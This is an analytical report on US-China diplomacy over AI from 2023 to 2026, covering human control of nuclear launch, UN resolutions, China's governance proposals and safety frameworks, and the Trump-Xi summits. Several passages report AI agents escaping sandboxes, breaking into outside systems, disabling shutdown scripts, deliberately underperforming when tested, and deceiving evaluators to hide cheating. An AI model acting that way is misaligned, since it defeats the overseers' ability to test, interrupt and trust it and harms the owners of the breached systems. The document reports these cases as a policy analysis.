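Suppose a satellite detects several bright heat sources over a rival's missile fields. A model trained to sort such signals classifies them as launches rather than fires. A second model combines the satellite data with radar and intelligence reports, estimates that forty missiles are on their way and gives a 95 percent probability that the attack is real. A third ranks possible responses and warns that the country's own missiles will be destroyed in eleven minutes. An officer reads the summary aloud, and the head of state approves the first option.

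The government has kept the Lima promise because a person made the decision, although AI contributed to every earlier step. If the first model misclassified something harmless as a missile, the later models relied on that error, and the head of state had no time to discover it.

Armies have few real examples to train such systems on. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* points out that a model may do well in simulations but poorly in an actual crisis. It also warns that operators under pressure may rely too much on a machine's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's. A leader could then keep formal control of the decision while having very little influence on it.

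A machine that launched missiles by itself after losing contact with headquarters would seem to break the promise. The Lima sentence does not settle whether humans would still be in control if a leader ordered in advance that missiles be launched if the warning system ever reported fifty incoming warheads. A human would have made the decision, perhaps months before the attack, but a machine would determine when to launch. The sentence also leaves armies free to use AI to transmit the order and guide the missiles afterwards.

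Both armed forces are interested in using AI in the earlier steps. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. She found that Chinese sources stress better strategic early warning, describe command and decision-making as major areas for AI, and expect AI to improve targeting and missile guidance. American sources show similar interests. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces called AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

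Leaving these steps out of the promise may not be a mistake. ORF notes that AI might reduce false alarms, in which case a ban on AI in early warning could make accidental war more likely. ORF also reports that some Chinese strategists worry about relying too heavily on AI.

Britain and France go further and say they will keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Because it includes "informing", their promise covers at least some of the assessment and advice that comes before a launch order. In the example above, a government that followed it would need people to check the critical findings before they reached the head of state.

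### The Lima statement and the five questions

The statement is not binding, but it is stronger than an ordinary readout because the two governments separately published nearly the same words, so neither could easily deny having agreed to them.

The presidents' statement identifies a specific decision that must stay with people, which makes it more definite than the general phrase "AI under human control". But it does not set a threshold, such as a minimum time for deliberation or a requirement that a person check the raw sensor data before any launch. RSIS considers it an open question how governments should define human control in nuclear command.

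The commitment to human control over nuclear launch places equal obligations on the United States and China, and these are unusually easy to keep equal because they apply in the same way to a small arsenal as to a large one. RSIS put the American arsenal at 3,708 warheads in 2024, and China's at far fewer but growing quickly. Limits on AI training runs would be harder to keep equal.

Neither side can check whether the other is keeping the promise. An inspector would need to see the software and procedures of a rival's nuclear command, which states guard more closely than almost anything else. The presidents proposed no inspections, notifications or exchanges of information. Omitting them probably made the agreement possible, but it means that negotiators gained no experience of verification from Lima that they could use for a slowdown.

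In Lima, Xi and Biden promised to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, which each would very likely have done anyway. Sullivan told reporters that he was not suggesting anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. The Biden administration had adopted its own prohibition in a national security memo a month before the Lima meeting, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep the decision, because a machine that could start a nuclear war without permission would take away their control over their own forces.

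### Why some analysts value it

The statement's main claim to importance is that it was the first of its kind. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said the two countries had never made such a statement before. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) called it the first substantive joint statement by the two leaders on the national security risks of AI, though he conceded it might sound like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit". Sullivan helped negotiate the statement, so his praise deserves some skepticism. But the Reuters report in ThePrint also described the agreement as the first of its kind, and noted that it combined nuclear arms and AI, two subjects on which the governments had made little progress. Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* described it as the one notable development in an American readout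 that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

A practical argument for promising human control is that, like a narrow ban on autonomous weapons, it requires little now but may matter more later. If AI-assisted warning shortens the time for a decision to a few minutes, a general may argue that only a machine can respond fast enough, but would then have to ask the leader to break a public promise to the other side. In Lima, Sullivan described the danger as long-term.

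The agreement also shows that Beijing will sometimes accept a mutual promise about AI while it is in dispute with Washington over Taiwan and chips, which counts against the view that China refuses every such promise on principle. It is much weaker evidence of how China would respond if the promise required it to stop building something it wanted. It is also discouraging that the two governments took nearly a year to negotiate a sentence that required so little of them, although part of the delay may have come from Beijing's particular dislike of nuclear talks.

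### The General Assembly vote of 2025

In late 2025 the United Nations considered a broader version of the same idea. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also called resolution 80/23, takes note of Xi and Biden's Lima statement and urges other countries to make similar ones. It also demands human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, so it covers the warning and assessment steps that the Lima statement leaves out.

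The resolution also suggests how nuclear powers could put a promise like the one made in Lima into practice. The Assembly urged them to publish policies confirming that AI in these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they carry those policies out. A published policy would give foreign governments a more detailed commitment to ask about, though it would not let anyone inspect a command centre.

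Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

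China and the United States, whose statement the Assembly had just cited, therefore both declined to support the resolution. The resolution went further than the statement, so declining to support it did not mean abandoning the statement. According to RSIS, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command, while Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. RSIS says China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers but gives no details.

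China's abstention put it closer to the majority than the United States, as in the Assembly's vote on autonomous weapons the same day. The other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty all voted no. China may have abstained partly for diplomatic reasons, since it seeks the goodwill of many countries that supported the resolution, and an abstention offends them less than a no vote would. But the resolution was not legally binding and most countries already supported it, so a country that wanted stricter limits on military AI and was waiting only for others to join could have voted yes.

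No later text has defined the terms of the Lima statement or set out a way to verify it. After leaving office, Sullivan argued that Trump and Xi should reach a similar agreement and get their officials working on the subject. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has since described a wider understanding on military AI, but no published joint statement includes it. On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control and warned against building AI into nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states, including China and the United States, boycotted the conference, according to WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

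## China's own proposals for governing AI, 2023 to 2026

Other governments drafted or negotiated the wording China agreed to at Bletchley, Paris and Lima, and they may be the reason it included no limit on AI development. Since 2023 China has also written its own proposals. If Beijing wanted other countries to join it in limiting what AI can do or how fast developers improve it, it could have said so in these documents without anyone's approval.

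### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) in Beijing in October 2023, the same week that the United States tightened its chip controls. The Initiative contains five demands that Chinese officials have repeated ever since. Every country, whatever its size or political system, should have the same right to develop and use AI. Developers should share the technology on open-source terms. Countries should not form "exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI. They should not disrupt the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which is how Chinese officials usually describe American export controls and sanctions. The United Nations should host discussions about an international institution to govern AI.

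China also asked for a testing system based on levels of risk, and for developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That phrase appears in a long sentence that also asks developers to improve explainability and data accuracy. China did not describe any test that a developer or another government could use to tell whether an AI was still under human control.

In the Initiative, China proposed no limit on the capability of civilian AI or the speed of its development. The "gradual approach" it recommended applied to how governments should make rules together, not to AI development. Its request that major countries be "prudent and responsible" in the research, development and use of AI covered only the military field.

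### The capacity-building resolution and the Action Plan

The UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building on 1 July 2024, without a vote. This means helping countries that have little AI to obtain computing power, data and trained people. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution, including the United States. China had co-sponsored the US resolution on safe AI that spring. The Chinese resolution is not binding and covers only civilian AI. In it, the Assembly also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. This is a much milder objection to trade barriers than the one in the Initiative, and the United States could evidently accept it.

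At a UN summit that September, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi followed up by announcing a capacity-building project, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. A year later the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional grouping led by China and Russia, welcomed the resolution and supported the UN's "core role" in AI, as GMT8 Press (2025) reported. The members added that they would consider their own priorities and domestic laws. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces the declaration. Its opening lists nine states but omits India, which is also a member.

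China presented a longer programme at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The version published by Xinhua, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". The plan covers infrastructure, data, industry, energy use and standards as well as safety. On safety, it proposes risk assessments, stricter management of riskier systems, and shared information about threats. These measures would not limit how quickly laboratories could train larger models.

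In a speech the same day, Premier Li Qiang promoted AI development even more strongly. Geopolitechs (2025) summarises his three suggestions as making AI accessible to everyone, innovating together "to achieve more breakthrough AI technologies", and governing AI jointly. Li also proposed a new international organisation for AI.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments signed the agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi addressed that year's conference. Xi had promoted the idea at a 2025 meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, when the organization's leadership, structure and timetable were still unclear, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Before the signing, no country had formally announced that it would join, as The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the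 World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) noted.

Twenty-nine countries signed at the ceremony and eight more soon afterwards. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists 16 signatories in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The signatories include Russia, Iran, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Vietnam and South Africa. The United States, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and all members of the European Union are not on the list. In September Singapore was considering an invitation, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

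A Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and create working groups. According to SESEC's summary, WAICO's three priorities are capacity-building, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and helping the UN play a larger role. The matching work includes building open-source projects together. China says in its Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) that the organisation will guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Neither account mentions a power to inspect laboratories, set capability thresholds or penalise members.

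Even if WAICO had such powers, its membership would be an obstacle, because China is the only member whose companies compete at the frontier. A Council ban on training runs above a certain size would restrict DeepSeek and Moonshot but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. China would be slowing down alone, which no Chinese leader has suggested. WAICO claims to be open to every state, so the United States could in principle join, but China designed the organisation and hosts it.

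Access to technology is probably the main attraction for members. Xi said that China was answering "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese standards. A Chinese commentary summarised in China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) presents WAICO as one of two paths for the world, the other being an American path based on export controls. If the Chinese government also sees WAICO as an alternative to US policy, the organisation is a poor place for it to negotiate with the United States.

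### China in the UN's AI bodies

The General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members, summarises evidence on risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together once a year, starting in Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections, and China voted in favour.

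China has good reasons to prefer the UN, where each country has one vote and most members are developing countries that want what China offers. At the launch of WAICO, Secretary-General António Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", which is close to Beijing's argument.

Supporting these bodies commits China to very little, because the panel cannot issue rules and the Dialogue is only a forum for discussing them. In the Initiative, China had suggested a potentially stronger institution "to govern AI", but it has not publicly said what powers that institution should have over Chinese laboratories. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China hosts annually, has since proposed a UN-centred framework for frontier AI. The proposal is more specific than the Initiative about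 which systems it would cover, but it came from experts, not the government.

The panel may still influence the debate in China. On 21 September 2026 it published its first thematic brief, which reviewed an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into another company's systems. 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a report republished by a local Chinese broadcaster under a headline about how countries could work together to keep AI within bounds, described how the agents had deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating. By then, the committee that writes China's AI safety framework had included a similar case.

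### From a remote possibility to a present trend

China's main technical document on AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration, has issued a version every September since 2024. It wrote the first, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), partly to implement Xi's Initiative, according to the document's introduction.

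The AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 said that a future AI might seek power, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, released a year later, added that loss of control could happen quickly, through a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence. It also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website connected this principle to threats to human survival and the possibility of "AI breaking loose".

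After version 2.0 appeared, a large state-affiliated think tank accepted that highly capable AI might escape control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it judged this unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI, which reported the ranking, also noted that China's official arms control white paper discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but not the use of AI for cyberattacks or other weapons of mass destruction.

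TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September 2026, is mostly about things that had already happened. Its preface says that AI has already begun to accelerate its own progress by optimising and improving itself, which the official English version calls a "self-accelerating trend" (quoted in Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). The preface also asks whether "the speed and direction" of the technology will exceed what people can foresee and control. Thorbecke thinks the committee published in English to reach Western readers, although it had also provided an English text of version 1.0.

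A separate box in the document covers AI systems that have disobeyed people. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, models that deliberately did badly when they detected that they were being tested, and a model that broke out of its test environment into a real outside system to raise its score. According to the document, such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI and to trust safety tests. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got around a testing sandbox belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

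The framework says the acceleration should be watched with vigilance but does not recommend slowing down in response. Its opening principles call the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" and encourage regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new technology and make mistakes under supervision. They also ask for prompt measures against risks to human survival and for research into shared norms on catastrophic AI risks. The call for research is the closest China has come in writing to an opening for negotiated limits, but the framework proposes only to study such norms and does not say what they might forbid.

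Version 3.0 also treats American policy as a safety problem. The committee's list of risks to computing infrastructure includes "individual countries" using export controls to create barriers to development and cut off supplies of chips and software. A chip shortage can make an AI service less reliable, but this classification puts measures that slow Chinese AI in the same list of dangers as models that deceive their testers.

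### Xi's line on human control

In July 2026, Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should "always remain under human control", repeating the wording of the 2023 Initiative. The Initiative had made this a task for developers. Now the country's leader was assigning the state the job of building the laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under control, as DW reported.

Two months after the speech, TC260 put the same four measures, almost in Xi's words, into version 3.0's principle on preventing loss of control. It also named WAICO as a platform for international cooperation, where version 1.0 had asked only for "open platforms". A leader's words can therefore enter a technical document within one revision. Because version 3.0 repeats the speech, it is not independent evidence of official concern about control.

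Xi's sentence allows a slowdown but does not require one. If scientists found that they could not control the next generation of models, a government that took the word "always" literally would have to stop companies from building them. Xi did not draw this conclusion. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that in the same speech he renewed China's objection to "overstretching" national security, by which he meant American limits on sharing technology.

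### What Chinese developers must do

Version 3.0 of the framework is not law. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed by the state broadcaster in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. A company that ignored it might have trouble with the regulator later, but nobody can be fined just for breaking it.

The guidelines on AI agents, issued by the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies in May 2026, are more demanding. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. If an agent asked to change one flight starts cancelling a customer's other bookings, for example, its developer should be able to notice, step in, block the agent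 and restore the bookings.

This is a real but vague obligation to build certain controls. The Straits Times reports that developers must "improve" their ability to do these things, which sets no minimum standard. The guidelines also concern how agents behave in use, so the company in the example could train a far more capable agent the next month, as long as it worked on the controls too.

More exact rules may follow. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight standards for agents, six of them priorities for the next year or two. The proposals mainly address leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems, but they also include constraints on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. A standard that capped autonomy would limit how companies could deploy agents and might make the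 most autonomous ones less profitable to develop.

The strongest obligations are still the registration and testing that companies must complete before releasing a model to the public. These let the state delay a product but not the research behind it. The tests also have gaps. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre under the Cyberspace Administration, said in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find poisoned training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Li Yangchun, of a state research institute, described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Anthropic has suggested placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed this.

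### Equal rights and equal limits

Some of China's wording supports the view that a right to develop AI can coexist with limits on it. In the Initiative, China asked for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules". If governments capped the size of training runs in every country, China would have the same rights as the United States. Developing countries would lose little, since few of them could train a frontier model soon and all could keep using existing ones. China also already puts conditions on its own developers by making them register models before release.

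A cap on frontier AI development might suit China's economic plans. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June 2026 that the country's greatest advantage "was never about building the largest model" but lay in its factories and cost-conscious businesses, according to Asia Times (2026). If he is right, China could gain a great deal from spreading today's AI through industry while frontier development slowed everywhere. However, Zhu was discussing business competition and did not propose a cap.

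The opposite view is that Beijing's idea of development rights leaves no room for a slowdown while China is behind, because an equal cap would preserve the American lead. The columnist Chen Xia, whom Asia Times also quotes, accused Washington of promoting global AI rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, reportedly said that Chinese model makers "may need to speed up their pace" before they encounter the risks that American companies discuss. If many in the industry agree, companies will treat warnings about frontier AI as a reason to catch up.

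Neither view fits the texts completely. China has objected to export controls so consistently that it would find it very hard to accept a slowdown that left them in place. It has not ruled out a cap that applied equally to everyone and came with access to chips, but it has never proposed one, although it had little to lose by doing so. If Washington had refused, Beijing could have presented itself as the more responsible power, as it did after the Paris summit.

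China's proposals set no point at which a developer should stop, probably because the leadership has not decided to accept such limits and the drafters will not propose them first. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had shown in 2025 that Chinese experts could write one. The diplomatic texts may omit limits because the Initiative and WAICO are meant for developing countries, which want access to AI and have no frontier laboratories to restrain. Beijing might save any offer of limits for private talks with Washington. But this does not explain why the safety frameworks, which are written for developers and specialists, omit them too.

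The five demands may be less rigid than they look. In version 3.0, TC260 concedes that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on open models and that developers cannot repair every copy, which seriously qualifies the demand for open technology. By late October 2026 China had also introduced its own AI export controls. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described these in a headline as "not the end of open weight", meaning that Chinese companies could still give models away. But because Beijing now restricts some AI exports itself, its objection to American controls is partly about who imposes them and on whom.

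## The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The meetings gave Beijing three good occasions to offer limits on AI, if it was saving such an offer for private talks with Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. The written terms contain nothing about the pace of AI development, limits on what models can do, or verification.

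### From Beijing to New York

Trump's trip to Beijing in May was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, Chinese promises on rare earths, and new boards for trade and investment, but nothing on AI. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed after the summit an agreement to start official talks on AI, according to Quartz (2026). The White House may have left this out because it addressed the fact sheet to "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry".

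In May, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped to reach an agreement to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors, and that talks could begin within four to eight weeks. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such an agreement would mainly restrain others and leave the two leading powers free to keep building. It could still require China to give something up, because terrorist groups can also download the open models that Chinese companies release.

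By July, Quartz reported, Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on overseas access to the most capable of those models, while Washington was considering limits on their use by American companies. The plans were separate, and neither government had offered its own as part of a bargain.

The talks took about four months to arrange. Reuters reported in July that Bessent would lead the American side in September, in the first official AI dialogue with China under Trump. Its sources expected Beijing to take a month to decide which ministries would send people, and said China wanted technical rather than political talks. In Geneva in 2024, by contrast, American technical experts had met a delegation led by a Chinese diplomat.

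China's request for technical talks has at least two possible explanations. China may want technical officials to work out the definitions and tests that any threshold would need. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected the first meeting to get about that far, with the two sides trying to agree on "what defines a frontier AI model", as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) quotes him. Even that would be hard. A definition based on computing power would probably cover American companies first, since they have more chips, while one based on test scores would cover Chinese companies within months. The request could also be a way to avoid discussing a slowdown, which technical officials have no authority to promise.

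In the end, senior politicians led the talks. Four days after Curi and Caputo's *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026) appeared, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, identifies the three as the leaders of their countries' trade negotiations. They met at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The state-run China Daily called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Both governments had described the Geneva talks in nearly the same words, but those talks led to no second round.

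China's state radio described the New York session as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism. He Lifeng and Bessent also deal with tariffs and chips, so they could in principle exchange a concession on one subject for one on another. Washington refused such an exchange in 2024, when it rejected "chips for safety". But a quarrel over tariffs could also stop the AI talks, just as a quarrel over Taiwan stopped the arms control talks.

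### Two lists of results from Washington

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. In his opening remarks at the White House on 24 September, he said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and to keep its development under human control (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). According to China's readout, Xi also told Trump they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Misuse is the easiest AI risk for two rivals to discuss because they can blame it on criminals without having to question how fast their own companies are moving.

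Late on 25 September the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published a list of eight points the next day, which Xinhua carried in English as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Each list has only three sentences on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), carried by ChinaTechNews, quotes both passages.

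| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | The two countries agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
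| The term "super intelligence" | The two leaders agreed to use it | Absent |
| Pace, capability limits or verification | Absent | Absent |

The two versions match closely enough that neither government could easily deny having agreed to the dialogue or the channel, but they differ on what to call the technology. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." China's eight points don't mention this agreement, and the AI clauses in the Chinese original, published by the state broadcaster's news service, use 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. Perhaps Xi agreed out of politeness and his officials ignored it, or perhaps the White House made too much of a passing remark.

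Trump adopted the term "superintelligence" (SI) because he dislikes the term AI, so in official American usage an "SI incident" could be any chatbot's leak of customer data. Researchers reserve the word for far more capable systems, the kind of AI that the Future of Life Institute wanted to prohibit in 2025. If American and Chinese negotiators ever discussed such a prohibition, they would first have to establish that they did not mean to ban all AI. The American name for the dialogue also suggests that the two governments agreed to discuss the most advanced systems, although their terms do not specify this.

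China's first point is that the relationship should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The White House had already used "fairness" and "reciprocity" in May. Diao Daming, a scholar of American politics at Renmin University, told state radio that reciprocity means a balance of rights and obligations. Applied to AI, this would support equal limits on development and give Chinese negotiators an argument against any slowdown that left American export controls in place. But both governments used "reciprocity" to describe their relationship as a whole and did not connect it to AI.

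Diao also came closer to the subject of a slowdown than either government did. He repeated Xi's remark about capability and responsibility almost word for word, but said that the two countries should manage the "pace and direction" of AI's development. Less than two weeks earlier, China's new safety framework had expressed concern about AI's "speed and direction". Managing the pace need not mean reducing it, and Diao was speaking as an academic. Still, the broadcast shows that a Chinese commentator could say on state radio that the two governments should manage AI's pace together.

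China Economic Net, another state outlet, proposed a more conventional agenda on 1 October. It said the dialogue should seek agreement on the boundaries of AI's use, keeping systems safe and controllable, malicious use, and emergencies. It also complained that technological and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation. The proposed boundaries concern how people apply AI, so a laboratory could comply with all of them and still train larger models as fast as its chips allowed.

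### What an incident channel can do

The most concrete result of the September summit was the channel for incidents, through which a quick explanation might keep an accident from becoming a confrontation. In June, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, investigators in Beijing might well have taken the intrusion for American espionage. With a working channel, American officials could explain that nobody had ordered the intrusion, name the company responsible and report when it had shut the agent down. Chinese officials could do the same if a Chinese model broke into an American network.

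Beijing would not have to believe the explanation, however. Chinese investigators would want to check it against the company's records of what the agent did and on whose instructions, but the agreed terms give them no right to see those records. The terms also do not define an incident, name the offices that will answer, or set a deadline for reporting. It is unclear, for example, whether a government would have to report a model that deceived its testers but never left the laboratory. Such a case would be among the most useful for judging whether AI is getting out of control, but a government would probably be reluctant to share it with a rival.

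The channel would not slow AI development either, because a company could report a serious incident through its government and start training a more capable model the next day.

China and the United States have also had trouble using the crisis lines they already have. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The equipment was available and the danger of misunderstanding was obvious, but China refused to talk as a form of protest. Officials could refuse a call about AI for the same reason, and an AI agent can do a great deal of damage in the hours before they agree to talk.

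The balloon comparison is somewhat unfair to the new channel. The balloon was China's own and its discovery was embarrassing, whereas many AI incidents would be a company's fault, which makes it easier for a government to admit what happened. If China were the victim, it would have good reason to answer a call. The two governments also seem to know that their military contacts are weak, since the Chinese list includes a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, to be concluded "as soon as possible". Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough at the summit, but considered its steps important because working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The channel is likely to work best for accidents in which neither side has much to hide.

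Incident reporting between the two governments might eventually help modestly with verification. If American security services had independently detected an escaped Chinese model and Beijing then reported it accurately, Washington would have evidence of Chinese honesty that a declaration could not provide. Several such reports would not prove that China was keeping a limit on training, but they would give American officials some basis for judging its later statements. The same would be true of American reports to Beijing.

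### What the leaders said at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Nobody has produced a joint text from the meeting that sets limits on AI, so accounts of its results depend heavily on the source. Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's published account included Xi's usual line that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

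Other reports make the meeting sound slightly more or less substantial. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", while News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump said both men want to cooperate on safety rules. "Joint" guardrails would be rules that both countries accept, which is close to mutual restraint, whereas "minimum" guardrails would only be few or weak ones. Trump gave no example, so it is impossible to tell whether he meant limits on training, tests before release or simply more meetings. BigGo Finance also reports that he and Xi discussed superintelligence with strong interest but did not define it, so they may have been talking about AI in general.

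Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said the agreement meant that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

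These versions would have quite different effects. Suppose an officer sends out a swarm of armed drones and the drones choose their own targets. The army would violate an agreement that requires humans to take part in "any" military decision, because no person decided whom to attack. If the agreement covers only the launch of major operations, the officer's order to begin would be enough to comply. Under the first version, China would have accepted a much stricter rule than the one it has proposed in Geneva since 2022. The second would require very little, since no government is likely to let a machine start a war on its own.

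Even the weaker version would extend the Lima statement beyond nuclear weapons. But both governments published the Lima promise, whereas Bessent described this one in a television interview. Unless Beijing confirms it, the agreement remains an American official's recollection of a conversation. Bessent also had an interest in presenting the trip as a success, and he listed the agreement among its major achievements when the negotiators had no tariff deal to announce.

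Neither version concerns the speed of AI development. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

### Washington's objections

The United States was not ready to offer an AI slowdown at Shenzhen, although people who ask whether China would accept one often assume that it is. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. The headline of Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) draws a sharper contrast between Trump rejecting global rules and Xi calling for cooperation on safety.

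In September, when the chief executive of Anthropic and others were calling for slower AI development, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins", ABC News reported. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that he also dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China in the AI race. His Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent defended the measure afterwards and said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips.

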